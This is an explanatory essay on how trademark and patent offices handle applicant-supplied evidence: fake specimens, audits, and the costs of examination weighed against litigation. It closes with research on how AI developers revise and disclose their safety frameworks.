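Patent examiners test an application mostly against documents that the applicant did not write. A US trademark examiner also has to decide whether the applicant sells anything under the name, and for this relies on the applicant's declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the mark is in use, and on a specimen showing that use. For example, an applicant that sells no pedals could submit a photograph of another company's pedal with its own mark, "Kestrel", pasted over the maker's name. Outsiders can see the same photographs, and the office later asks some owners for more proof, so the trademark register shows unusually clearly how applicants cheat when an examiner relies on evidence they produced themselves.

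### Fake specimens

Examiners refused one US application filed in 2012 because its specimen was digitally altered, and 9,252 filed in 2017 for the same reason. Most of the refused applications came from China, where some local governments paid about $800 for each US registration. The filing fee was under $300, so an applicant could profit without selling anything.

To find out how many fake specimens examiners were missing, Beebe and Fromer (2020), in *Fake Trademark Specimens*, drew a random sample of 365 from the 6,752 applications from China in 2017 that covered only clothing and claimed the mark was already in use. They looked for breaks in the image around the label, crooked or doubled tags, prices in yuan, and other companies' brands on the same product. One garment with a ROOZOOE tag had the name Chanel running down its sleeves. They also used Google's reverse image search to find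 copies of the pictures online, and looked for specimens that applicants had already filed for other marks. A photograph of snow boots for the mark VANCOL appeared on numerous websites, yet the office had registered VANCOL without objecting to the specimen.

Beebe and Fromer counted an application as fraudulent if it had at least one of eight such signs. By that test, 244 of the 365 applications (66.9%) were fraudulent. Of these, 59.8% reached publication, when other businesses can oppose a mark, and 38.9% reached registration. In written answers to the Senate, Beebe and Fromer (2020) estimated that one year's applications in one class of goods led to about 1,757 fraudulent registrations. Examiners had refused only 13.4% of the sample for altered specimens.

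The most common sign of fraud, found in 44.4% of the sample, was an unpronounceable name such as KXCFCYS. It is also the weakest sign, because genuine sellers on Amazon use such names too. Without it, the estimated share of fraudulent applications falls to 39.7%, and 24.1% of those applications were registered. These percentages imply that about 99 applications counted as fraudulent only because of the name, and that about 60 of those were registered. The examiners may have been right to accept many of them. The lower estimate is safer, and it still means that about a quarter of the applications with a suspicious specimen were registered.

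Nobody checked whether the applicants were selling the clothes. Some of them may have had real products but careless photographs, and a convincing fake would have shown none of the signs. This uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error of about five percentage points.

If clothing was typical of all Chinese applications that year, 28,585 Chinese applications were fraudulent, or 14.0% of all use-based applications to the US office from any country. Without the unpronounceable names, the figure is 8.3%. Beebe and Fromer chose single-class applications because they are cheap to file and so likely to attract fraud, and clothing because it is a popular class, so the true rate among Chinese applications was probably lower. However, the 14.0% excludes fraudulent applications from other countries, and applicants outside China accounted for 29% of the altered specimens that examiners caught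 between 2012 and 2017.

A later government audit suggests that the problem continued after the office first tried to fix it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Controls over Examination of Trademark Filings* (2021) covers 448 applications from late 2019 and early 2020 that examiners had approved. In 167 of them (37%), the specimen had at least one sign of fakery. The auditors chose the applications by judgment, so the 37% does not apply to the whole register. Their findings about how examiners behave are more useful. In 140 cases, the examiner had first refused the specimen as a fake and then accepted a replacement or an explanation, and in 41 of those the new material looked fake too. Individual examiners' refusal rates for fake specimens ranged from 0 to 20%, and two examiners could reach opposite conclusions about near-identical tags from the same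 applicant.

Beebe and Fromer describe an application for the mark SWTDDY with a specimen that closely matched one already filed for a different mark. The office refused the application seven times over its specimens before registering the mark.

### Random audits of existing registrations

A US trademark owner has to file a declaration of continued use, with a new specimen, between the fifth and sixth years after registration and again at each ten-year renewal. In 2012 the US Patent and Trademark Office began a pilot in which it randomly picked 500 registrations whose owners had filed these declarations and asked the owners for more proof of use. Half of the registrations failed, with 16% cancelled because the owners did not reply and another 34% losing some of their listed goods or services.

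The office made the audits permanent in November 2017. It draws registrations at random from the declarations that owners file, but only those that list at least four items in one class of goods or services, or at least two items in each of two classes. The auditor then picks two items in each audited class and asks the owner to prove use of the mark on both. JD Supra's *Decluttering at the USPTO Via a New Audit Program* gives the example of a registration for shoes, shirts, pants and hats, where the office might ask about the shirts and hats. An owner who cannot prove both has to prove everything else on the list. This is a harder test than the original application, in which the applicant sends one specimen per class and chooses which item to show. (A regulator that read only a sample of AI safety reports closely could borrow the idea.)

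GAO's *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024), an audit for Congress, reports that the USPTO audited about 2,400 registrations in fiscal 2018 and about 5,000 a year after that. Among owners who replied, the share who had to delete goods or services fell from 57% in fiscal 2018 to 49.5% in fiscal 2021, and averaged 53%. The USPTO's *Post registration audit program statistics* give a cumulative share of 47.6% through September 2025, after 35,942 audits, and list 5,107 complete cancellations. The two averages may treat unanswered audits differently, but GAO's yearly figures show a decline.

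The decline could mean that owners are becoming more careful. The office can't tell, because its computer systems do not track whether unaudited owners are removing unused goods in case of an audit. The penalty is mild, since an owner who claimed too much loses registration only for the goods it wasn't using and pays $250 for each class affected. Several lawyers told GAO, though, that the audits help them persuade clients to claim less.

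Failure rates also depend on how the owner got the registration. Foreign owners who apply through the Paris Convention or the Madrid Protocol, both treaties, need no specimen before registration and only have to declare that they intend to use the mark. The USPTO's *Post Registration Proof of Use Pilot Status Report* breaks down the pilot's failure rates by type of registration.

| Route to registration | Evidence of use before registration | Pilot, from 2012 | Fiscal 2018–21 | November 2017 to September 2025 |
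|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the United States | Specimen | 27% | 49% | 43% |
| Paris Convention | None | 56% | 66% | 64% |
| Madrid Protocol | None | 61% | 69% | 67% |

The percentages are shares of audited registrations from which the owner deleted something. The pilot totals include owners who never replied, unlike the fiscal 2018–21 totals, so it is safer to compare the rows than the columns. In each period, the percentage was at least 17 points lower for registrations that began with a specimen. The gap is some evidence that even a weak check at the start keeps out false claims, although part of the gap must come from foreign owners copying a long list of goods from a registration at home, where nobody asked them to prove use.

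GAO multiplied the 49.5% failure rate by the 2.8 million registrations in force and concluded that more than 1 million may list goods or services that the owner does not sell. The audited registrations probably do not represent the register as a whole, although officials told GAO that they do. The audit exempts registrations with only one or two items, which are presumably the most accurate, so it makes the register look worse than it is. It also leaves out registrations less than five years old, which would have included most of the marks registered using fake photographs after 2015, and this probably makes the register look better than it is.

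Most of the false entries are probably exaggerations rather than frauds. Owners have long claimed more goods than they sell in order to get broader rights. The audit also produces wrongful refusals. One lawyer told GAO that clients had deleted goods they really were selling, because finding proof the office would accept cost more than the goods were worth to them.

Registering a mark without using it harms whoever wants the name next. If somebody had registered Kestrel for pedals with a doctored photograph, the engineer would have to choose another name, buy the mark, or pay for a challenge. One company reported in 2019 that it had spent millions of dollars trying to buy a mark that nobody was using. Trademark lawyers call registrations of unused marks clutter. Such registrations last a long time because the owner of a fake one has nothing more to prove for at least five years.

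### Tip-offs, borrowed lawyers and mass sanctions

The office first asked competitors for help by setting up a mailbox where anyone could send evidence that a specimen was fake, such as the original photograph without the mark, up to 30 days after publication. Fenwick & West's *Fake Specimens* points out that senders never heard what happened, and that an applicant caught with a fake would probably get six months to send a better specimen. According to early reports, doctored applications kept reaching publication even after a protest.

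Congress later wrote such protests into law, but few of them challenge false claims of use. In fiscal 2022, only 42 of 3,811 letters of protest were about non-use. Between December 2021 and June 2023, the office received 122 letters about non-use and passed 58 to examiners, who refused 18 applications because of them.

In August 2019 the office began to require applicants based abroad to use a US-licensed lawyer, who could lose that licence for filing false papers. Some filers responded by naming lawyers who had never agreed to represent them. Applications from China dipped as a share of the total and then recovered, ending fiscal 2020 up 34% on the year before. The Inspector General's auditors found that examiners refused altered specimens about as often when the applicant had a lawyer as when they did not. Five lawyers had filed 20% of the suspect applications but only 6% of all applications.

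Dishonest applicants also changed their fakes. The office tried software that could analyze every incoming image, but officials told GAO that it stopped working once applicants switched to slightly altered pictures and photographs of fake online shops. Some sent false invoices. The office rejected a proposal to require a photograph of every item on the list because dishonest applicants may respond to requests for more evidence with more false evidence. Officials thought the requirement would burden honest applicants and barely slow dishonest ones.

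Examiners were also short of time. The queue of unexamined applications grew from 139,674 in early 2020 to 539,477 in early 2023, and the office moved suspicious filings to a separate team so the other examiners could keep working. GAO acknowledged the trade-off but criticized the office for never stating how much fraud it would tolerate.

The Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 made it easier to remove a bad registration. Anyone can now ask the office to expunge a mark that the owner has never used, or to re-examine one that was not in use by the required date. The petitioner can remain anonymous and plays no part after filing, and the office decides in about five months. The head of the office can also start a case. Previously, the office generally had to wait for the owner's next declaration, even if it knew a registration was false.

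From December 2021 to June 2023, these procedures produced 476 cases, 148 of them started by the office, and removed 2,615 goods and services from the register. That is very little compared with a million doubtful registrations. Lawyers told GAO that they file a petition when a registration blocks a client, and that nobody pays them to clean up the register. Rivals leave bad patents unchallenged for the same reason.

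Mass sanctions have removed far more. On 6 August 2025 the USPTO terminated over 52,000 applications and registrations connected to one foreign filing firm, Seller Growth. According to Mondaq's *USPTO terminates over 50,000 trademark applications and registrations*, the firm contracted with US lawyers to misuse their credentials, signed their names itself, and filed false specimens in at least 2,500 applications. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the office threatened to sanction another firm over more than 19,000 submissions. The USPTO's May notice, *Fighting fraud* (2026), reports 11 orders in six months, covering around 10,500 filings.

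The Seller Growth order removed about ten times as many filings as the random audits had cancelled outright in nearly eight years. The office decided that it could not rely on anything the firm had submitted, and it did not test the 52,000 claims of use, so the firm's honest clients lost their filings too. An applicant can usually revive a terminated application only by proving that the order should not have included it. The method works at scale because it relies on evidence that filers do not prepare for an examiner, such as payment records, account details and the pattern of signatures. It catches filing mills but would miss a careful applicant with one fake photograph.

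The office has since added targeted audits to the random ones. According to Mondaq's *USPTO to target fake trademark specimens of use with expanded audit program*, they focus on declarations that appear to include altered images or printouts from "specimen farms", websites set up to make goods look as if they are for sale. Targeted audits should catch more fakes per hour of work. But they cannot show how accurate the register is, and mixing their results with the random ones would make the failure rate jump even if nothing else had changed.

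### The United Kingdom after 2007

By the time the US office was adding checks, the British office had dropped one. Until 2007, British examiners refused a new mark if they judged it confusingly similar to an earlier one. *The Trade Marks (Relative Grounds) Order 2007* (2007), in force from 1 October that year, left it to the owner of the earlier mark to raise such conflicts in an opposition. The EU's trademark office has the same rule.

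The office still looks for conflicts. Osborne Clarke's *Quiet revolution hits brand registration procedure* explains that an examiner who finds an earlier mark tells the applicant, who gets one chance to argue or to narrow the list of goods. If the examiner still sees a conflict, the applicant can withdraw or go ahead, and if the applicant goes ahead, the office notifies the earlier owner. The company that already sells Kestrel pedals would therefore get a warning and could decide whether to oppose the engineer's application.

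According to SOLO IP's *UK relative grounds opposition changes* (2008), the government appointed extra officials to hear appeals from an expected "tidal wave" of oppositions. As with the Dutch patent lawsuits, the number of oppositions would be weak evidence about the quality of the register, because some owners cannot afford a dispute.

*Trade Mark Cluttering* (von Graevenitz, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2012), a report to the British office, examined whether registers were filling up with marks that got in other people's way. It found some evidence that firms try to avoid examination for conflicts, so examiners probably deter some applications that would otherwise add to the clutter. Applicants in particular fields and countries reported that clutter was a problem, but the study found no strong evidence that it had become systemic. The study was exploratory and did not isolate the effect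 of the 2007 change, so it offers only mild reassurance about relying on owners to object.

The British approach suits conflicts between marks better than it would suit false claims of use. The office can easily identify the owner of an earlier mark, and that owner knows its own business and has a reason to object. A false claim of use mostly harms people who have not yet thought of the name, so the office has nobody to notify.

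## Comparing the cost of examination with the cost of litigation

Examiners miss some bad filings, and rivals don't challenge many of the ones that get through. A government deciding how much to spend on examiners has to compare the cost of more thorough examination with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. Lawyers and economists have made this comparison in most detail for US patents, and they disagree about the result.

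### Lemley's case for light examination

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2001) argued that it would waste money to have US patent examiners spend more time on each application, as critics of the office mostly wanted around 2000. Economists call people rationally ignorant when they choose not to find something out because the answer is worth less than it costs. Lemley thought the office was right to stay fairly ignorant of whether its patents were valid, because hardly anyone ever needs to know.

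Each year, the patent office was granting about 150,000 patents, but owners filed only about 1,600 lawsuits, involving at most 2,000 patents. Lemley guessed that only about 5% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit or earn royalties. Owners let nearly two thirds of patents lapse early by not paying renewal fees. Companies often want patents to impress investors, to have something to trade if a competitor sues, or because managers track how many they get.

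Lemley then estimated the cost of doubling examination time from 18 to 36 hours per application. He assumed that the cost of a new application, including the applicant's lawyers, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, which would add $1.52 billion a year. Companies were spending about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on negotiating licences. If closer examination led to 10% fewer patents, it would save 10% of that spending, or $262 million, and the added cost would be nearly six times the saving.

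Lemley also tried assumptions more favorable to examination. If owners licensed 15% of patents and spent more on each deal, the saving would be $476 million. If the extra hours stopped 46% of patents, the share that courts were striking down, the saving would be $1.21 billion. Neither saving would cover the cost of the extra examination. He added that closer examination might save companies up to $443 million a year in payments for bad patents that they license only because a lawsuit would cost more.

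But he changed these assumptions one at a time. He got the $443 million by assuming that closer examination stops 10% of patents. If it stopped 46%, that figure would be about $2 billion, and the total saving would exceed $3 billion, twice the cost. That total is too high, because his figure for the payments is an upper limit and much of the money only moves from one company to another. Still, his conclusion depends on how many bad patents the extra hours would stop, and in 2001 nobody had measured that.

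His premise that few patents matter has held up better. Lemley (2026), in *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy*, counts more than 300,000 new patents and 3,000 to 4,000 lawsuits a year. Both numbers have roughly doubled or more since 2001, so lawsuits are still about as rare relative to patents.

### Kieff's case for registration alone

Lemley wanted to keep examination, because nobody knew how many worthless applications a registration-only office would attract, and examiners at least make applicants narrow claims that would otherwise cover a whole industry. Kieff (2003), in *Law and Economics of Present Patent-Obtaining Rules*, went further and described a hypothetical office that would register applications without examining them, publish them online and charge a modest fee, perhaps $1,000. Courts would drop or weaken their presumption that a patent is valid, since nobody would have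 checked it.

Lemley's argument rests on the many patents that never matter. Scott Kieff argued that a court can decide more cheaply than an examiner even on a patent that does matter, because the evidence against it is usually in private hands. A company that already sells a folding pedal with a magnetic latch can easily prove it, and will do so if the engineer sues. An examiner would have to find the pedal by searching.

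Kieff's example was Amazon's patent on buying with one click. During the 1999 Christmas season, a court ordered the bookseller Barnes & Noble to make its online customers click at least twice. Barnes & Noble found earlier technology that cast doubt on the patent, and an appeal court lifted the order. Kieff presented this as a competitor doing the examiner's job, though he put Barnes & Noble's legal fees for the first seven weeks at more than $1 million. But the company later settled and took a licence. The patent ran its full term without a court deciding whether it was valid, as Schankerman and Schuett (2020) point out in *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, so other online shops got no benefit from the evidence.

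The United States used a registration system for patents between 1793 and 1836, and Duffy (2019) says in *Reasoned Decisionmaking vs. Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that this system made every patent less reliable. Kieff conceded that his conclusions would probably depend on data that nobody had yet collected.

### The comparison as a formula

John Duffy also objected that "rational ignorance" is close to a truism. Everyone stops gathering information once more of it would cost too much, so the phrase cannot tell an office where to stop, and he found no sign that the patent office had ever worked this out. The calculation is easy to write down, at least. Examination is worth its cost when

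*N* × *b* × *d* × *h* × *H* > *N* × *c* + *W*

where

- *N* is the number of filings
- *b* is the share of them that are bad
- *d* is the share of the bad ones that examination catches
- *h* is the share of bad filings that would ever do harm if examiners missed them
- *H* is the cost of the harm that each of those does, including any lawsuit
- *c* is the cost of examining one filing
- *W* is the total cost of wrongful refusals.

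Suppose that 400 of 1,000 filings are bad, that examination catches half of them, and that 2% of bad filings would each cause $1 million of harm. Of the 200 that examiners catch, four would have caused harm, so examination saves $4 million, or $4,000 per filing. The US office spent about $4,200 on each application in 2016, so at these made-up values examination would cost slightly more than it saved, even if it never refused a good invention. If 5% of bad filings caused harm, it would save $10,000 per filing, well above its cost.

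An office that already examines filings can use the formula to decide whether to examine more, with *d* as the extra share of bad filings it would catch and *c* as the extra cost. On Lemley's figures, doubling examination time would save under $1,000 per application and cost more than $5,500.

The formula adds up everyone's costs regardless of who pays them. Applicants pay for examination, while much of the cost of a bad patent falls on other companies and their customers. Lemley accepted this point but thought accused companies should bear some of the cost, because their interest in the outcome makes them research the patent properly.

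### Frakes and Wasserman's reply

Frakes and Wasserman replaced several of Lemley's guesses with estimates from their study of examiners who got less time per application after each promotion. They predicted that doubling examination time would reduce the number of patents by 27%, or about 80,000 a year.

The office decides about 430,000 applications a year, so doubling examination time would add 7.7 million hours. At $31 to $114 an hour, depending on the examiner's grade, this would cost about $660 million a year.

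To estimate the saving on lawsuits, they counted each patent once for every lawsuit in which its owner asserts it. They expected one year's applications to produce 5,561 of these patent-lawsuit pairs, and doubling examination time to prevent 2,436 of them, or 44%. They estimated the average cost of a lawsuit at $539,949, using data on legal fees and on how far cases go (41% end at an early stage and only about 4% reach trial). Because many lawsuits involve several patents, the cost per pair is $234,761, which makes the saving on 2,436 pairs $572 million a year. Most of these lawsuits would happen years after the examination, so the saving is worth about $491 million in present value.

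Fewer reviews by the patent office's own judges would save another $112 million. The remaining $301 million would come from applicants spending less on lawyers. Frakes and Wasserman had found that examiners with less time send out more rounds of objections, and they predicted that doubling examiners' time would remove 0.56 rounds per application. That would save $602 million at $2,500 a round, but they halved the figure because they had doubts about the method.

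| Effect of doubling examination time, per year | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in spending on patent lawsuits | 10% | 44% |
| Saving on disputes | $262 million | $603 million |
| Cost of examiners | Included in next row | $660 million |
| Change in applicants' costs | Up $1.52 billion, including fees for examiners | Down $301 million |
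| Overall | Loss of $1.26 billion | Gain of $244 million |

The extra lawsuits prevented explain only part of the difference between the two results. Even if closer examination cut spending on disputes by 44% from Lemley's estimate, it would save about $1.15 billion, less than the $1.52 billion he estimated it would cost. Lemley also assumed that a stricter office would make more work for applicants' lawyers, while Frakes and Wasserman found that it would make less.

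### Which inputs decide the answer

Frakes and Wasserman's net gain depends on that finding about lawyers. Without the $301 million it adds, their savings are $603 million, which is $57 million less than the cost, and elsewhere in the same presentation they call zero the conservative assumption in its place. But their estimate leaves out the higher prices customers pay, the products competitors abandon, and the research other inventors drop because of bad patents. Harm of only $57 million a year would close the gap, and the true figure is probably much larger.

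They also left out wrongful refusals. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*, they wrote that they "would hope" the 80,000 refused patents were invalid. If many were good inventions, *W* could cancel the gain. This is a real possibility, because the comparison of the five largest offices found that most American refusals broke the office's own standard. However, an examiner with more time might also make fewer such mistakes.

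The litigation figure is uncertain too. It ranges from $332 million to $882 million when Frakes and Wasserman vary how far lawsuits go, and from $432 million to $2.3 billion when they vary how much money is at stake. They also assume that giving all examiners more time would have the opposite effect to promoting them. A reviewer in Jotwell asks whether the office could hire enough new examiners of similar quality, and whether $660 million is too low an estimate for an office that already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents.

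Closer examination can be worth its cost if it stops some bad patents before anyone has to fund an expensive search to challenge them. Lemley (2012), in *Fixing the Patent Office*, likewise expects improvement but not an end to bad patents. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, doubted that spending $40,000 on an application instead of $20,000 would make it any more likely to survive a $1 million challenge, and he is right that no affordable examination matches a well-funded search. His question about what counts as a bad patent is harder to answer, because the courts have changed the legal tests several times and a patent that was valid when granted may not be valid now.

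An office could also spend the extra hours only where *h* is high. Tu and Lemley (2022), in *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents*, recommend closer examination of patents on approved drugs, because the office can tell early that these are likely to matter. Lemley's original argument depends on not knowing which patents will end up in court, so it is much weaker for drugs. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that time pressure leads examiners to grant low-quality patents on secondary features of drugs. But Tu and Lemley warn that examiners had copied and pasted some of their rejections, so more time alone may not make them more thorough.

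Lemley reports that the US patent office's new leadership has since increased examiners' workload and given them less credit for their work, and that staff are leaving "in droves". He also objects that the office refuses many petitions to review patents, although these reviews are cheaper and quicker than jury trials. If companies have to take those disputes to court instead, removing each bad patent that an examiner misses will cost more.

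### Why good courts do not solve the problem

Lemley, Kieff, and Frakes and Wasserman all count what happens to patents that reach a dispute. Schankerman and Schuett model the whole process, including the choices inventors and competitors make at each step. In their model, inventors would develop some inventions only with a patent. They would develop the rest anyway, so patents on those raise prices without benefiting the public. Only the inventor knows which kind an invention is.

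In Schankerman and Schuett's model, an inventor decides whether to pay the fee and apply, and examiners detect some of the unneeded applications. An inventor who gets a patent offers a competitor a licence, and the competitor either accepts it or goes to court. Courts in the model never make mistakes. Schankerman and Schuett set the model's parameters so that its predictions matched US data, including the share of applications granted, how often companies sue, and how often courts uphold patents.

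They estimate that 60% of US applications are for inventions that do not need a patent, and that the patent office refuses 48% of these. Out of 1,000 applications, the office would refuse 288 of the 600 unneeded ones and grant the other 312, along with the 400 that are needed, so 44% of the patents it grants would be unneeded. This is not a rate of legal error, because the legal test is whether an invention is new and inventive, not whether the inventor needed a patent.

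Even perfect courts would remove few of these 312 patents. Only 17%, or about 53, are valuable enough for a competitor to consider a lawsuit. The owners of about two thirds of those prevent a challenge by offering a licence that costs the competitor less than going to court, which leaves about 18 open to challenge. Customers may gain nothing from a cheap licence. The engineer could charge her rival a high royalty on each pedal and pay back a lump sum so that the rival accepts, and both companies would then charge more for pedals.

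Schankerman and Schuett in effect used the model to test Kieff's proposal. In the model, a registration-only system made society 5.2% worse off than the present system, and worse off than having no patents at all. The best policy detected 82% of unneeded applications and improved on the present system by 3%. Doubling the resources for each examination, paid for by higher fees, brought half of that gain. This is consistent with Frakes and Wasserman's findings, which came from a different method.

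The exact percentages are less reliable than the mechanism. The model has one inventor facing one competitor, and the share of inventions that need a patent has to be inferred because nobody can observe it. Some of the harm comes from the licence deals, not from weak examination. In the model, banning the lump-sum payments improved the outcome by 3.6%, more than the best examination policy did.

### Fees as a filter

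An office can discourage weak applications without examining them by charging higher fees. A fee deters an applicant when it exceeds what the applicant expects to gain, so it works best if it bears more heavily on weak applications than on strong ones. Suppose a strong application has a 95% chance of success and a weak one has a 50% chance. If the office charges $1,000 on filing, both applicants pay the same. If it instead charges $1,000 only when it grants the patent, the strong applicant pays $950 on average and the weak one pays $500. A filing fee is therefore better at deterring weak applications, but Schankerman and Schuett note that the major patent offices collect most of their fees after filing.

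Moving the fees forward has only a small effect by itself. If the office spent the extra money on examiners, it could raise its detection rate from 48% to 55%, which would improve the outcome by 0.8%. The best policy in the model combines much stricter examination with fees about five times today's. The higher fees reduce the number of applications, so the office can afford to examine each one properly.

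Fees also discourage good inventors. In the model, the best policy leads to 7% fewer of the inventions that need a patent. The effect would probably be largest for small firms, since a fee is harder to pay before an invention has earned anything. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing Patent Office Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2023) describes a package by Frakes and Wasserman that combines the fee change Wasserman proposed to the Senate with limits on repeat applications and more time for examiners.

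A fee does not screen out invalid patents that are worth money, because an owner who expects to collect royalties on a dubious patent will pay $5,000 as readily as $1,000. Examination lowers the chance of getting such a patent.

### How weak examination attracts weak applications

The formula treats the number of filings and the share of bad ones as fixed, but both depend on how well the office examines. Suppose a patent on a worthless idea would bring its owner $10,000 in royalties from companies that would rather pay than fight, and applying costs $3,000. If a careful office grants 25% of such applications, the expected royalties are $2,500, less than the cost of applying, so nobody files.

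Now suppose the office falls behind and its examiners hurry. The chance of success rises to 40% and the expected gain to $4,000, so filing a worthless idea becomes profitable. The new applications leave examiners even less time for each one. If the chance of success reaches 55%, filing becomes profitable for ideas worth only $5,500 in royalties, and more people apply. Schankerman and Schuett credit Caillaud and Duchêne (2011) with showing that lax screening can start such a vicious circle. *The Patent Spiral* (Ford 2016) describes a similar cycle. In Ford's account, examination normally keeps bad patents out both by refusing them and by making them costly to seek.

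The office can stop the cycle by hiring examiners faster than applications grow, or by raising the fee above the expected gain. Hiring too few examiners only slows the cycle.

The largest offices differ in ways that fit this account. The Japanese and European offices spend more on each application than the American one and apply a stricter standard. Repeat filings add to the American office's backlog and make its refusals less final. Lemley cites a study by Quillen and Webster that found the US office eventually granted 97% of applications, after allowing for refiling. In Europe and Japan, the office examines an application only if the applicant requests it, so examiners spend no time on ideas their owners have given up, and the higher spending per application pays for fewer but more reliable examinations.

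These differences do not prove that weak examination caused the American backlog, because the countries also differ in industries, fees and lawyers. American applications have risen from about 270,000 in 1999 to about 600,000 a year, and much of that growth surely comes from real invention.

The vicious cycle, in which poor examination attracts more filings, requires filings that keep their value when nobody has checked them properly. Applications for utility models in Japan collapsed after the patent office stopped examining them, but an unexamined utility model was worth little because its owner could not enforce it without an examiner's opinion. In the United States, by contrast, a patent from a hurried examiner gets the same presumption of validity in court as one from a careful examiner.

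## Studies of the safety documents AI developers have published

Nobody has an estimate of how many AI safety documents are bad, which is needed to decide whether examining them is worth the cost. Researchers have instead compared successive versions of the documents, scored their contents and, at a few companies, read the private evidence behind them. Only the last of these methods can do much to test whether a statement about a model is true.

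### How developers revise their frameworks

A developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions, such as a list of changes, an announcement, or a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu split the frameworks into commitments, meaning statements that bind the developer to a practice, however weakly, and checked whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each one in the next version, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the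 developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety document to test every new model on 200 weapons-planning problems before release, but says in the next version only that it "may" do so. The change is announced if the company's announcement says the tests are now optional. It is partially announced if the company says only that it has "updated its approach to testing", because readers learn where to look but not what changed. It is silent if the announcement doesn't mention testing.

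Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these changes (36%), partially announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). Zhu's strict rate of 64% counts both the partially announced and the unmentioned changes, while the lenient rate of 30% counts only the unmentioned ones.

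Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at the point where AI substantially sped up research, giving "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version of its safety document dropped the 2x and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of its safety document but not for the largest, version 3.0, in which 58 of 86 material changes were unannounced or only partially announced. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

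Of the changes that developers made to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half of all material changes if 173 new commitments are included. Developers were also less open about loosening commitments than tightening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were made silently, against 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer a motive, since the people who write announcements may be more excited about what is new. The coding also records only the direction of a change, and a company can have a good reason to drop a test that no longer measures anything.

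The 95% confidence intervals are 59–69% for the strict rate and 26–35% for the lenient one. Because Zhu collected nearly every public version, the intervals describe how much the rates might vary if the same process of revision continued, rather than sampling error in the usual sense. They are probably too narrow, because changes in the same revision share an announcement and there were only eight revisions. Still, the result does not depend on any single company, since the strict rate was above 55% in seven revisions and 48% in the eighth. When changes are counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

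The coding is a bigger source of doubt, because language models did much of it. A Claude model, made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. In that review and a later round of checks, Zhu moved about 130 changes from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate would have been much higher under the first coding.

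Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly about which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below the 0.667 that the method requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were between announced and partially announced. On whether a change was silent or not, the models matched Zhu 94% of the time, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu was the only human coder, and the models worked from Zhu's instructions, so they could repeat any bias in the instructions.

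Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework. The strict rate of undisclosed changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, and one of the later five was by Naver, a Korean company that the law may not cover. But a company can justify a change without saying exactly what it changed.

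xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. If it published no justification elsewhere, it may have broken the California rule, although the law does not define a "material modification".

Silent changes would also affect the Illinois audit because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text treats each one as the new baseline. If the company had quietly made its weapons tests optional, the auditor would find it compliant even if it had not run them. Old versions can be hard to find. Developers replaced nine files with changed text while keeping the same address or version label, and two of the changes were material. Anthropic lists the changes to a separate framework that it wrote for legal compliance, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list.

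### What the scores measure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with less credit for "may consider" than for "will". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

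All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. An auditor could check the 20% threshold in the earlier example, but not a promise to avoid "severe" risk.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Scoring also takes judgment, and other rating groups rank the companies differently. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. More importantly, they scored whether a company makes a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They say that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

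The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including how developers train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell to 40 points, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last. The fall may be partly due to stricter scoring, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet that year (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports for scoring, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. The index scores disclosure, so a company can earn a point for a figure that nobody has checked.

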